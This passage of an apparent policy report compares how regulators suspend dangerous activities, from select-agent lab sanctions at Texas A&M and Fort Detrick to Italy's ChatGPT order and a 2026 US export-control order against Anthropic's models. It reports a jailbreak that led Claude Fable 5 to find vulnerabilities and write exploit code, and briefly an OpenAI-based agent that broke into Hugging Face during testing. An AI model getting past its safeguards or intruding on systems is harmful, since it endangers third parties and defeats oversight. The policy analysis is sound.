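The seven referrals in 2017 show what conduct leads to one. Two were apparently the laboratories that FSAP suspended that year, one of which had been on a corrective action plan and had failed to keep up the corrections it promised. Two others possessed select agents without being registered. Two state or local bodies had kept material in unregistered rooms, and one of them had let unapproved people handle it. The last was a Defense Department laboratory that had no responsible official or deputy, so nobody was formally in charge of compliance.

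FSAP has not always decided such cases consistently. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined incidents in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely before treating it as harmless. FSAP had referred incidents of this kind at some laboratories, but not two in 2014 at the health department, which helps run the program. Because FSAP had no written criteria for referral, it could not easily show that it had treated its own department like anyone else, though this does not prove favouritism.

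A fine may mean little to a federal laboratory because the money would only move from one part of the federal government to another. Suspension is probably the only sanction with much force. HHS OIG can legally fine a federal laboratory, since the 2002 law behind the program counts federal agencies among the "persons" it covers. No federal laboratory is publicly known to have paid a fine, although HHS OIG did not disclose who owned the laboratory in Wisconsin. FSAP can also refer a federal laboratory to its own department's inspector general, and in 2017 it referred the Defense Department laboratory to the Army's inspector general as well.

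### Texas A&M

The program's largest known fine was for a case that FSAP did not discover. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose laboratory animals to airborne *Brucella*. She was ill for weeks before doctors identified the cause. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university had to report the infection to CDC immediately, but it did not. The same year, blood tests indicated that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, also a select agent. The university did not report those exposures either.

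The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons, revealed both failures by requesting the university's records under Texas law. The university reported the brucellosis case to CDC in April 2007, more than a year late, and CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work. In June the group publicised the Q fever exposures. CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents on 30 June, and inspectors that summer found further violations, including that people without approval had access to agents.

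In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million. That was a record for the program, and it is still more than the five later settlements combined ($600,000). It was also far below the legal maximum, which was $500,000 per violation for an institution. Penalties for not reporting the infection and the three exposures could have reached $2 million if each failure to report counted separately, before adding anything the inspectors found. The suspension lasted into 2008, when CDC allowed the university to resume work.

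The illness alone would probably not have led to a full suspension. Laboratories report many exposures each year, and FSAP rarely suspends anyone over them. Texas A&M had hidden its cases, so CDC could not trust the university to disclose the next one. The NRC reached a similar judgment about the managers at Peach Bottom.

The case also shows that official statistics miss accidents that laboratories don't report. In an overview of February 2003 to December 2006, CDC counted 83 reports of theft, loss or release, five confirmed releases, and nine reports that involved an apparent breach of the rules. The Texas A&M infection happened in that period but could not have been among the 83, because the university had not yet reported it. Other laboratories may have hidden infections too. FSAP now makes some unannounced inspections and takes confidential complaints, but it still relies heavily on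 laboratories to report their own accidents.

### Sanctions without names

The Sunshine Project could identify Texas A&M because a state university has to answer records requests under state law. FSAP does not name the laboratories it suspends, refers or removes. Its annual reports give at most their type, such as "academic" or "commercial". HHS OIG's notice of the 2022 settlement gives only the state. For its deletions in the March 2021 letter, FSAP cited the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for information that another law protects. The 2002 law that created the present program restricts the release of information that would identify registered laboratories.

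The program withholds laboratories' names for security reasons. A public list of laboratories that hold anthrax or plague would help anyone who wanted to steal some, and a list of those with poor locks or unreliable inventories would help even more. The argument is strongest before a laboratory has fixed its weaknesses. In March 2021, for example, a thief could have taken a vial from the suspended laboratory with a fair chance that nobody would notice, so naming it then would have been reckless.

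Journalists and watchdog groups have objected to the secrecy for years. WKYC, a television station in Cleveland, called the laboratories "secretive" in its headline on the 2015 figures. People who live near a laboratory cannot learn whether FSAP has ever closed it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the program treats similar laboratories alike, and GAO found that it did not always do so. An unpublicized sanction does less damage to a laboratory's reputation, so it probably deters others less.

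Secrecy also protects less than it might seem to. Scientists name their institutions when they publish papers on their work with select agents, so a determined thief could identify many of the laboratories anyway. Sanctions at Texas A&M, Dugway and Fort Detrick, among others, have become public, and no known theft has resulted. The NRC withholds sensitive security details but names nearly every company it fines, including some that hold radioactive sources a terrorist might want.

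FSAP could address these objections without publishing a list of vulnerable laboratories. It could wait until a laboratory has corrected its problems or given up its select agents, then release the name and the reasons. If that is too risky, it could give each case a number and use the same number in every later report. The public could then see how long each suspension lasted and whether a referral led to a fine. People outside the government cannot reliably work out either from the current figures.

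## Fort Detrick, 2019: the suspension of the Army's main biodefence laboratory

In July 2019 FSAP suspended the registration of the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland, even though the government had strong reasons to keep the laboratory open. The institute had to stop all its work with select agents for about four months, and it took another four to regain its full registration.

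### A laboratory with few substitutes

The institute develops vaccines, drugs and tests against biological weapons and dangerous natural infections, mainly to protect troops. It has helped develop vaccines for Ebola and Zika and treatments for anthrax, according to Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020). It also investigates outbreaks among civilians.

The U.S. Army (2020) describes the Fort Detrick institute as the only Defense Department laboratory equipped for biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola. Other American laboratories have such facilities, but they could not easily take over a study already under way, because it depends on particular animals, staff and permissions. In March 2019, for example, the institute announced that the Food and Drug Administration had agreed to let it infect rhesus macaques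 with Ebola to test a treatment.

### The flood of May 2018

The problems began with the laboratory's treatment of waste water. Staff were supposed to disinfect liquid waste with bleach or other chemicals before pouring it down the drain. A steam plant then heated the waste to kill anything that had survived.

The reporter Alison Young describes that plant in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* It dated from 1953, and its replacement, which cost more than $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016. The tops of the storage tanks in the basement leaked, so operators tried to keep the tanks only half full. On 17 May 2018, after heavy storms, workers found the basement filling with water, which eventually reached four to five feet. Pumps pushed the floodwater into the tanks, and untreated laboratory waste ran out through cracks in the tanks.

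FSAP inspectors visited on 21 and 22 May and let some research resume. Three days later, an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilised waste onto grass near an open storm drain, which empties into a creek that runs through downtown Frederick. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, reported the spill that morning. Crews who checked some time later saw nothing and took no action. The base acted only on 30 May, after the same employee sent photographs.

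The Army says its tests found no pathogens, but those tests can't show that nothing escaped. The Army took the samples about a week after the spill, when rain had already fallen, and after months of questions it told Young that there had been only five swabs. She thinks the risk to the public was probably low, because the floodwater would have diluted any surviving organisms.

FSAP had not anticipated the problem, although its inspectors visited the plant every year. In a reply to FSAP in June 2018, the institute mentioned a pump that had been leaking in June 2015. Samuel Edwin, who directed CDC's side of the program, had run the institute's compliance for eight years before CDC hired him in 2016. He told Young that he had not known of any corrosion or leaks while he worked there. After the flood, CDC set up a task force and a new policy on how laboratories treat their waste water.

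### The first suspension

The institute halted its own work with select agents on 30 May 2018. FSAP imposed a formal suspension on 28 June, according to inspection records that CDC released under the Freedom of Information Act. CDC blacked out the scope of the suspension, which was presumably partial, like every other suspension FSAP reported that year.

As in the long reactor outages, the licensee stopped work first and the regulator then controlled the restart. The institute proposed a phased return in June. On 1 August FSAP told the institute that its answers to the inspection report were incomplete, and inspectors returned in September and October. By early January 2019 some laboratories at biosafety level 3, one step below the highest, were working under modified procedures, but the level 4 laboratories were still waiting for a new waste treatment system. Early that year FSAP accepted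 the institute's corrections and apparently lifted the suspension.

The new system treated waste in tanks with bleach instead of steam, then pumped the treated liquid into silos. The institute had tested the system before turning it on, but in March 2019 inspectors found that the institute had no way to confirm the system still worked as designed. Staff did not check whether the bleach kept its strength during up to ten days in storage, whether the pump still delivered 1.14 gallons a minute, or whether the mixture contained enough bleach before it left the tanks. Bleach weakens over time, so a system that passed its first test could later let living organisms through.

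An institute spokeswoman told Myers, a reporter for Army Times, that the switch to the chemical system had required many changes to equipment and procedures and "substantially increased the complexity" of working in containment.

### What the inspectors found in 2019

FSAP inspected the institute in late March and again from 3 June. It called the June visit a surprise inspection, although its team leader had emailed the institute the evening before, about 13 hours ahead. The television station ABC7 later obtained the findings and published many of them. The main ones, with FSAP's own grades, were:

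| When | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| March | A worker repeatedly stepped partway into a room with infected monkeys without a respirator | Serious |
| March | The institute's checks did not show whether staff had understood their training | Serious |
| March | Nobody could confirm that the chemical waste system was working as designed | Moderate |
| June | Staff propped open a door while moving large amounts of infectious waste | Serious |
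| June | Contaminated protective clothing lay in open bags where people without approval could reach it | Moderate |
| June | The inventory for one toxin was not accurate | Moderate |
| June | Rooms that should have been sealed had cracks | Low |
| July | Containment failed twice, on 1 and 11 July | Serious |

The June report concluded that the institute had "systematically failed" to implement adequate biosafety and containment procedures. Contaminated air could have reached workers near the propped-open door, who did not usually wear respirators. Britzky's *Army Biowarfare Lab that Tests Ebola and the Plague Failed Safety Inspection* adds that some staff had missed the periodic training required to keep working in containment.

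The institute had changed its rules on protective equipment several times in a year, and the inspectors saw this as a cause of these failures, many of which look like carelessness. The rules had become more complicated because the flood had led to new equipment. In some laboratories, staff now had to take off their protective equipment in several steps and wash their hands in different rooms. The inspectors saw more departures from procedure than on earlier visits and suggested a single, simpler routine.

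### The order to stop

On Friday 12 July, the day after the second breach, FSAP told the institute to stop all select-agent work in the affected laboratory areas until it had investigated the cause of each breach. The institute sent an explanation on Monday 15 July. Maryland's members of Congress date the cease-and-desist order to that day (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown*), but the institute's spokeswoman said the suspension began on 18 July. On either date, FSAP went from closing some areas to closing everything in less than a week.

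FSAP's published test for a full suspension is "imminent danger". Two breaches in ten days, after months of serious findings, fit that description better than the missing inventory records that led to one of the 2021 suspensions.

CDC also blacked out the details of the breaches. The news site Maryland Matters, citing the New York Times, reported that inspectors found leaks and mechanical problems in the new waste system but no exposure outside the laboratories.

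The Army said that nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas. Nothing in the released findings contradicts this, but it proves little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. The Army also said that there had been no risk to employees' health at any time. That is hard to reconcile with the March inspection, in which FSAP concluded that the worker without a respirator had been exposed to a select agent in the air. FSAP did not record that the worker fell ill.

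The Army did not formally notify Maryland's members of Congress of the suspension, and Van Hollen complained that he had learned of it from newspapers. CDC refused to give its reasons, citing national security. The details emerged in November, when the Frederick News-Post published a redacted inspection report.

### What stopped and what continued

The suspension halted research on Ebola, plague, tularemia (a rare bacterial disease) and Venezuelan equine encephalitis (a virus that can infect the brain). The Ebola study in monkeys went on hold. The institute could still keep its stocks of these agents in secure storage.

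The suspension stopped the institute's most dangerous work without closing the whole organisation. Staff could continue projects that did not involve select agents, and according to Gizmodo Australia, the institute could still advise on an outbreak.

This distinction mattered in early 2020, when the government wanted the institute's help with Covid-19. The new coronavirus was not a select agent, so the institute could study it while still under restrictions. The related virus that causes SARS was a select agent. If the government had listed the new virus too, the institute would have needed FSAP's approval for each set of studies in the first months of the pandemic.

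### The return to work

The institute announced on 22 November 2019 that it would restart on a limited scale, about 18 weeks after the suspension began. FSAP's conditions allowed a small number of studies, only in specified laboratories and by selected staff with extensive training. Both Army leaders and CDC had to approve each set of studies. The institute's commander, Colonel Darrin Cox, called this a "crawl, walk and run" approach in WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs*.

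CDC visited again in early 2020 and restored the full registration in a letter dated 27 March. The institute had been fully suspended or restricted for 253 days, since 18 July 2019. That was much shorter than the two-year closures at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse. But the institute had also halted work in May 2018, so it was closed or restricted for most of the nearly 22 months between then and the letter.

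The financial cost is much less clear than for the reactors. In February 2020 the Pentagon told Congress that it was withholding $104 million of that year's funds from the institute and an Army laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground. It cited the CDC shutdown and financial problems at both laboratories. It later agreed to release about $30 million. At the end of March, about 71% of the money was still on hold, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020).

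The $104 million hold covered two laboratories. The suspension contributed to it, but the Pentagon also wanted proof that the laboratories were controlling their spending and not charging twice for the same work. The Army secretary told Congress that their overhead rates had risen by double-digit percentages from year to year. The figure therefore doesn't measure what the suspension cost, and how much the institute would have received without the suspension is unknown. Nor is there a public estimate of how much the delay may have set back vaccines or treatments.

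The full restoration came as the pandemic was spreading, but the timing alone is weak evidence that CDC relaxed its standards. The four Maryland lawmakers who announced the decision said they had "fought hard" to get the institute the resources it needed for CDC's approval. They were describing help in meeting the standards, not pressure to lower them. CDC also had less reason to hurry because the institute was already free to work on the coronavirus.

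### The halt of February 2009

Ten years earlier, the institute had stopped its select-agent research without an order from FSAP. Its commander, Colonel John Skvorak, announced the halt in a memo dated 4 February 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*.

The problem was how staff checked the inventory. They looked for each item listed in the database, which could reveal a missing vial but not an unlisted one. The Army and the Defense Department wanted staff to start with the freezers and match every vial to a record. The Independent later reported that the institute had been keeping pathogens that its inventory did not list. Someone could have stolen an unlisted vial without leaving any gap in the records.

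The Army had reason to worry about theft. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, as its main suspect in the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before the government could charge him. The Army tightened its rules on staff and pathogen stocks that autumn, and the 2009 halt followed within months.

In 2009 the institute's commander stopped the work to meet a standard set by the institute's military superiors. In May 2018 the institute again stopped work before FSAP suspended it. The July 2019 order is therefore the best evidence of what FSAP itself will do, because the laboratory was still working when FSAP ordered it to stop.

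### How hard a test it was

A civilian health agency stopped work at a nationally important military laboratory and kept control of that work for eight months, even though the head of the agency's select-agent division had worked there. The Army had political allies and could have argued that national security required an exception. FSAP can evidently suspend even another part of the government.

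FSAP recorded an exposure and other serious failures at the institute in March 2019 but let research continue until July, 14 months after the flood. It may have allowed this extra time because of the institute's importance. But it waited longer with one of the laboratories it suspended in 2021, which had first reported inventory problems more than two years earlier. By that comparison, FSAP was not especially patient with the Army, though the two cases involved different dangers.

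The institute was also easier to suspend than a private company in some respects. It had no shareholders and could not go bankrupt. It did some research for universities and drug companies but did not depend on that work to survive. A long suspension could damage its budget and reputation, but the Defense Department would probably still have wanted a biodefence laboratory afterwards. A company that loses its main source of income for eight months may never reopen.

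The Army had little reason to contest the suspension. Its own inspectors accompanied FSAP's on the June inspection, and Army leaders had to approve each study when work resumed. In August 2019 the institute asked FSAP to reconsider the June inspection report, but there is no public sign that it went to court. A private owner, with revenue at stake and its own lawyers, might have fought much harder.

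Politicians also did not publicly press FSAP to back down. The Maryland lawmakers asked the Army what had gone wrong, how long it had known, and how it would bring the institute into compliance.

There is no public record of a fine. FSAP referred one entity for a possible fine in 2019, the same year as its only full suspension, so it may well have referred the institute. A fine would have meant little to a federal laboratory. The Pentagon's hold on funds was probably a stronger financial sanction, but it came from the laboratory's owner, not its regulator.

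The suspension also did harm that the public did not see. Delayed research may lead to deaths years later, but no one lost electricity, and no hospital lost a service it was using that day. The pandemic could have forced FSAP to choose between its safety conditions and an urgent public need, but FSAP never faced that choice because the coronavirus was not on the select-agent list.

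## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, and the powers governments now hold over AI developers

Governments have already stopped leading AI companies from providing a service, though not by revoking a licence. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew its chatbot, ChatGPT, from the country for four weeks. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic then turned them off worldwide. Both agencies used laws written for other purposes.

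### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see other users' data, including conversation titles. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision in which the Garante later fined OpenAI, traces the inquiry to press reports of that bug.

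On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. TuttoTech's *Il Tribunale di Roma ha annullato la multa* (2026) reports that the authority objected that OpenAI did not clearly tell people how it collected their data and had no adequate legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. The authority also objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13.

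OpenAI could not obey the order and keep ChatGPT running in Italy, because the chatbot has to process whatever its users type. The company therefore blocked access from the country, although the order did not ban the chatbot itself. Defying the order would have exposed OpenAI to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The inquiry continued, and TuttoTech describes OpenAI's compliance as only partial.

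Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the Garante used its control over the restart to obtain changes, but it asked for much less. OpenAI could meet the conditions within weeks by changing its website and sign-up process, without rebuilding its model. The Garante was applying privacy law, so it had no mandate to ask whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon.

OpenAI risked losing only the Italian market. ChatGPT was four months old, so few Italian firms or public services can have depended on it. The Garante could therefore stop it without worrying much about the effect on the economy.

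### The fine, and who can act now

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on radio, television and the internet. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026) lists four alleged violations: OpenAI had not told the authority about the March 2023 data breach within 72 hours, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a valid legal basis, had not been open with users about this, and had not checked their ages. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the fine was disproportionate and far exceeded its Italian revenue at the time.

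A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025. Judge Damiana Colla ruled on the appeal on 18 March 2026 in Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulling the whole decision, including the information campaign. She published her reasons in late May.

The case depended on which country's data protection authority had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data across several EU countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its main establishment. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU, and the Garante did not issue its decision until November.

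The Garante argued that it could keep the case because the alleged violations were already complete when the subsidiary gained that status. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the court found no legal basis for this distinction. Because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should have passed the case to Ireland.

The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out, so the ruling doesn't vindicate OpenAI's use of personal data. It is also a first-instance judgment and may not be final. But by 2026 the fine was no longer in force, whereas the temporary stop had led OpenAI to change the service within a month.

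The judgment also shows how a developer can change which regulator it faces. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any member state's authority could act against it. Now that it has one in Ireland, the Irish authority leads, and others can act alone mainly through urgent measures, which the GDPR limits to three months. Italy could probably impose another month-long stop in an emergency, but a lasting one would be much harder.

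### DeepSeek

The Garante used the same power on 30 January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become popular worldwide that month. The Garante had asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

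DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but unlike OpenAI, the company did not negotiate a return. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the ban as still in force more than a year later. A suspension gives a regulator leverage only if the company wants to come back, and DeepSeek apparently did not value the Italian market enough to accept the Garante's authority. The ban may still have protected Italians' data, but there is no sign that it changed how DeepSeek operates elsewhere.

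### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards diverted many requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. About 200 firms were in that program in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

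Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Senior officials learned of the finding.

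*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic called it a narrow flaw that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

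At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

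Because the order applied only to foreigners, Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned the models off worldwide. Italy's order about personal data had similarly led OpenAI to shut off ChatGPT in Italy.

The shutdown left Anthropic's other models available, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Companies whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model were the most exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such connections, including indirect ones through other firms' products. There is no public estimate of what the suspension cost Anthropic or its customers.

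### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to consult the public first. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, covers items that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and did not mention the jailbreak.

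The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user abroad gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let someone else run it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within those rules, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

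The government could reply that access to a model can be almost as good as having it. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Distilling a model is similarly laborious.

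The military-intelligence provision also fits poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, particularly for dangerous outputs such as attack code. Whether the framework could justify cutting off all foreign access would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, which was the point in dispute.

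These doubts did not help Anthropic in June. A criminal violation of the 2018 Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would keep a model running to test the law. The Act also exempts export-control decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other federal decisions. On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

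### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent senior executives, including its co-founder Tom Brown, to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained offline. The government evidently worried more about a widely available model with a known flaw than about a more dangerous one available only to approved users.

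Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are not in a published, binding legal instrument like an NRC confirmatory order. They resemble the commitments in a confirmatory action letter, because the government kept the power to issue another order if dissatisfied.

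It is unclear how much danger the suspension averted. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones from itself and its competitors, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If so, turning off Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can test the models too. The government has not published its own technical assessment.

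Some evidence suggests that politics played a part. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own partners, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls soon after the company fixed the flaw. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the administration's request.

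Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated Anthropic fairly. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the order's legal authority, the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

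The suspension also contradicted the administration's stated policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on new models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, yet ten days later a developer needed a licence to offer its product. The United States could stop a leading model within hours, but it had not shown that it had a settled way of deciding when to do so.

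### What the laws allow

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to reduce a serious risk and make it binding, much as the NRC does in a confirmatory order.

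The Act does not let the Commission stop training. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could build a dangerous model and use it for research without breaking this part of the law. After a withdrawal, a developer could also leave Europe and keep selling the model elsewhere.

American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but has no power under the law to block a model's release.

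New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the bill removed that ban.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but it would not be fined.

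| Law or accord | Stop training | Stop or restrict release | Withdraw a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only training on personal data | In practice | In practice | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in the EU | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US export controls | Not directly | For foreign nationals | For foreign nationals | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
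| California SB 53 | No | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | $3 million per repeat violation |
| White House accord | No | No | No | None |

Of the laws in the table, only the GDPR and US export controls are known to have stopped a leading AI service. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is months old, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used it. No government is known to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training a model, though some developers have paused training on their own.

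Export controls could come close to doing so. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until the second letter exempted them two weeks later. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could keep researchers away from the model they needed to fix. If it stayed in force for months, it could considerably slow development at any company that employs many foreign scientists.

### Proposals for a licence

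In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke their licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings. To hold a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The framework was only an outline and did not explain how the body would revoke a licence.

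The same senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a testing program at the Department of Energy and could not release them without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would not create a licence to operate.

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, comes closest to the NRC's power to order shutdowns. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The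 maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill has two large gaps. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have no revenue from the previous year, so the bill might not have covered Fable 5 in June unless the department treated it as part of an older system. A regulator may most need to stop a model when it is new, because that is when it is least familiar.

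The other gap concerns accidents during testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill excludes systems that a company does not offer to others and incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that prompted it.

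Other members favour approval before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a legal duty of care on developers. The bill would also override state AI laws, presumably including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the federal power proved weak or went unused, the public could have less protection than before.

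The National AI Charter Act, which the House Democrat Pramila Jayapal outlined on 1 October, most resembles the nuclear and select-agent regimes. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would also need government approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charters would need reapproval every ten years. Laboratories must renew their select-agent registration at least every three years.

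Having Congress charter the largest companies would make the decision more democratic but also more political. The NRC and FSAP can act on an inspector's finding within days, while Congress would have to agree on what to do about a company with employees and investors in many members' districts. Jayapal has not yet introduced the proposal as a bill, and her framework does not define "AI company".

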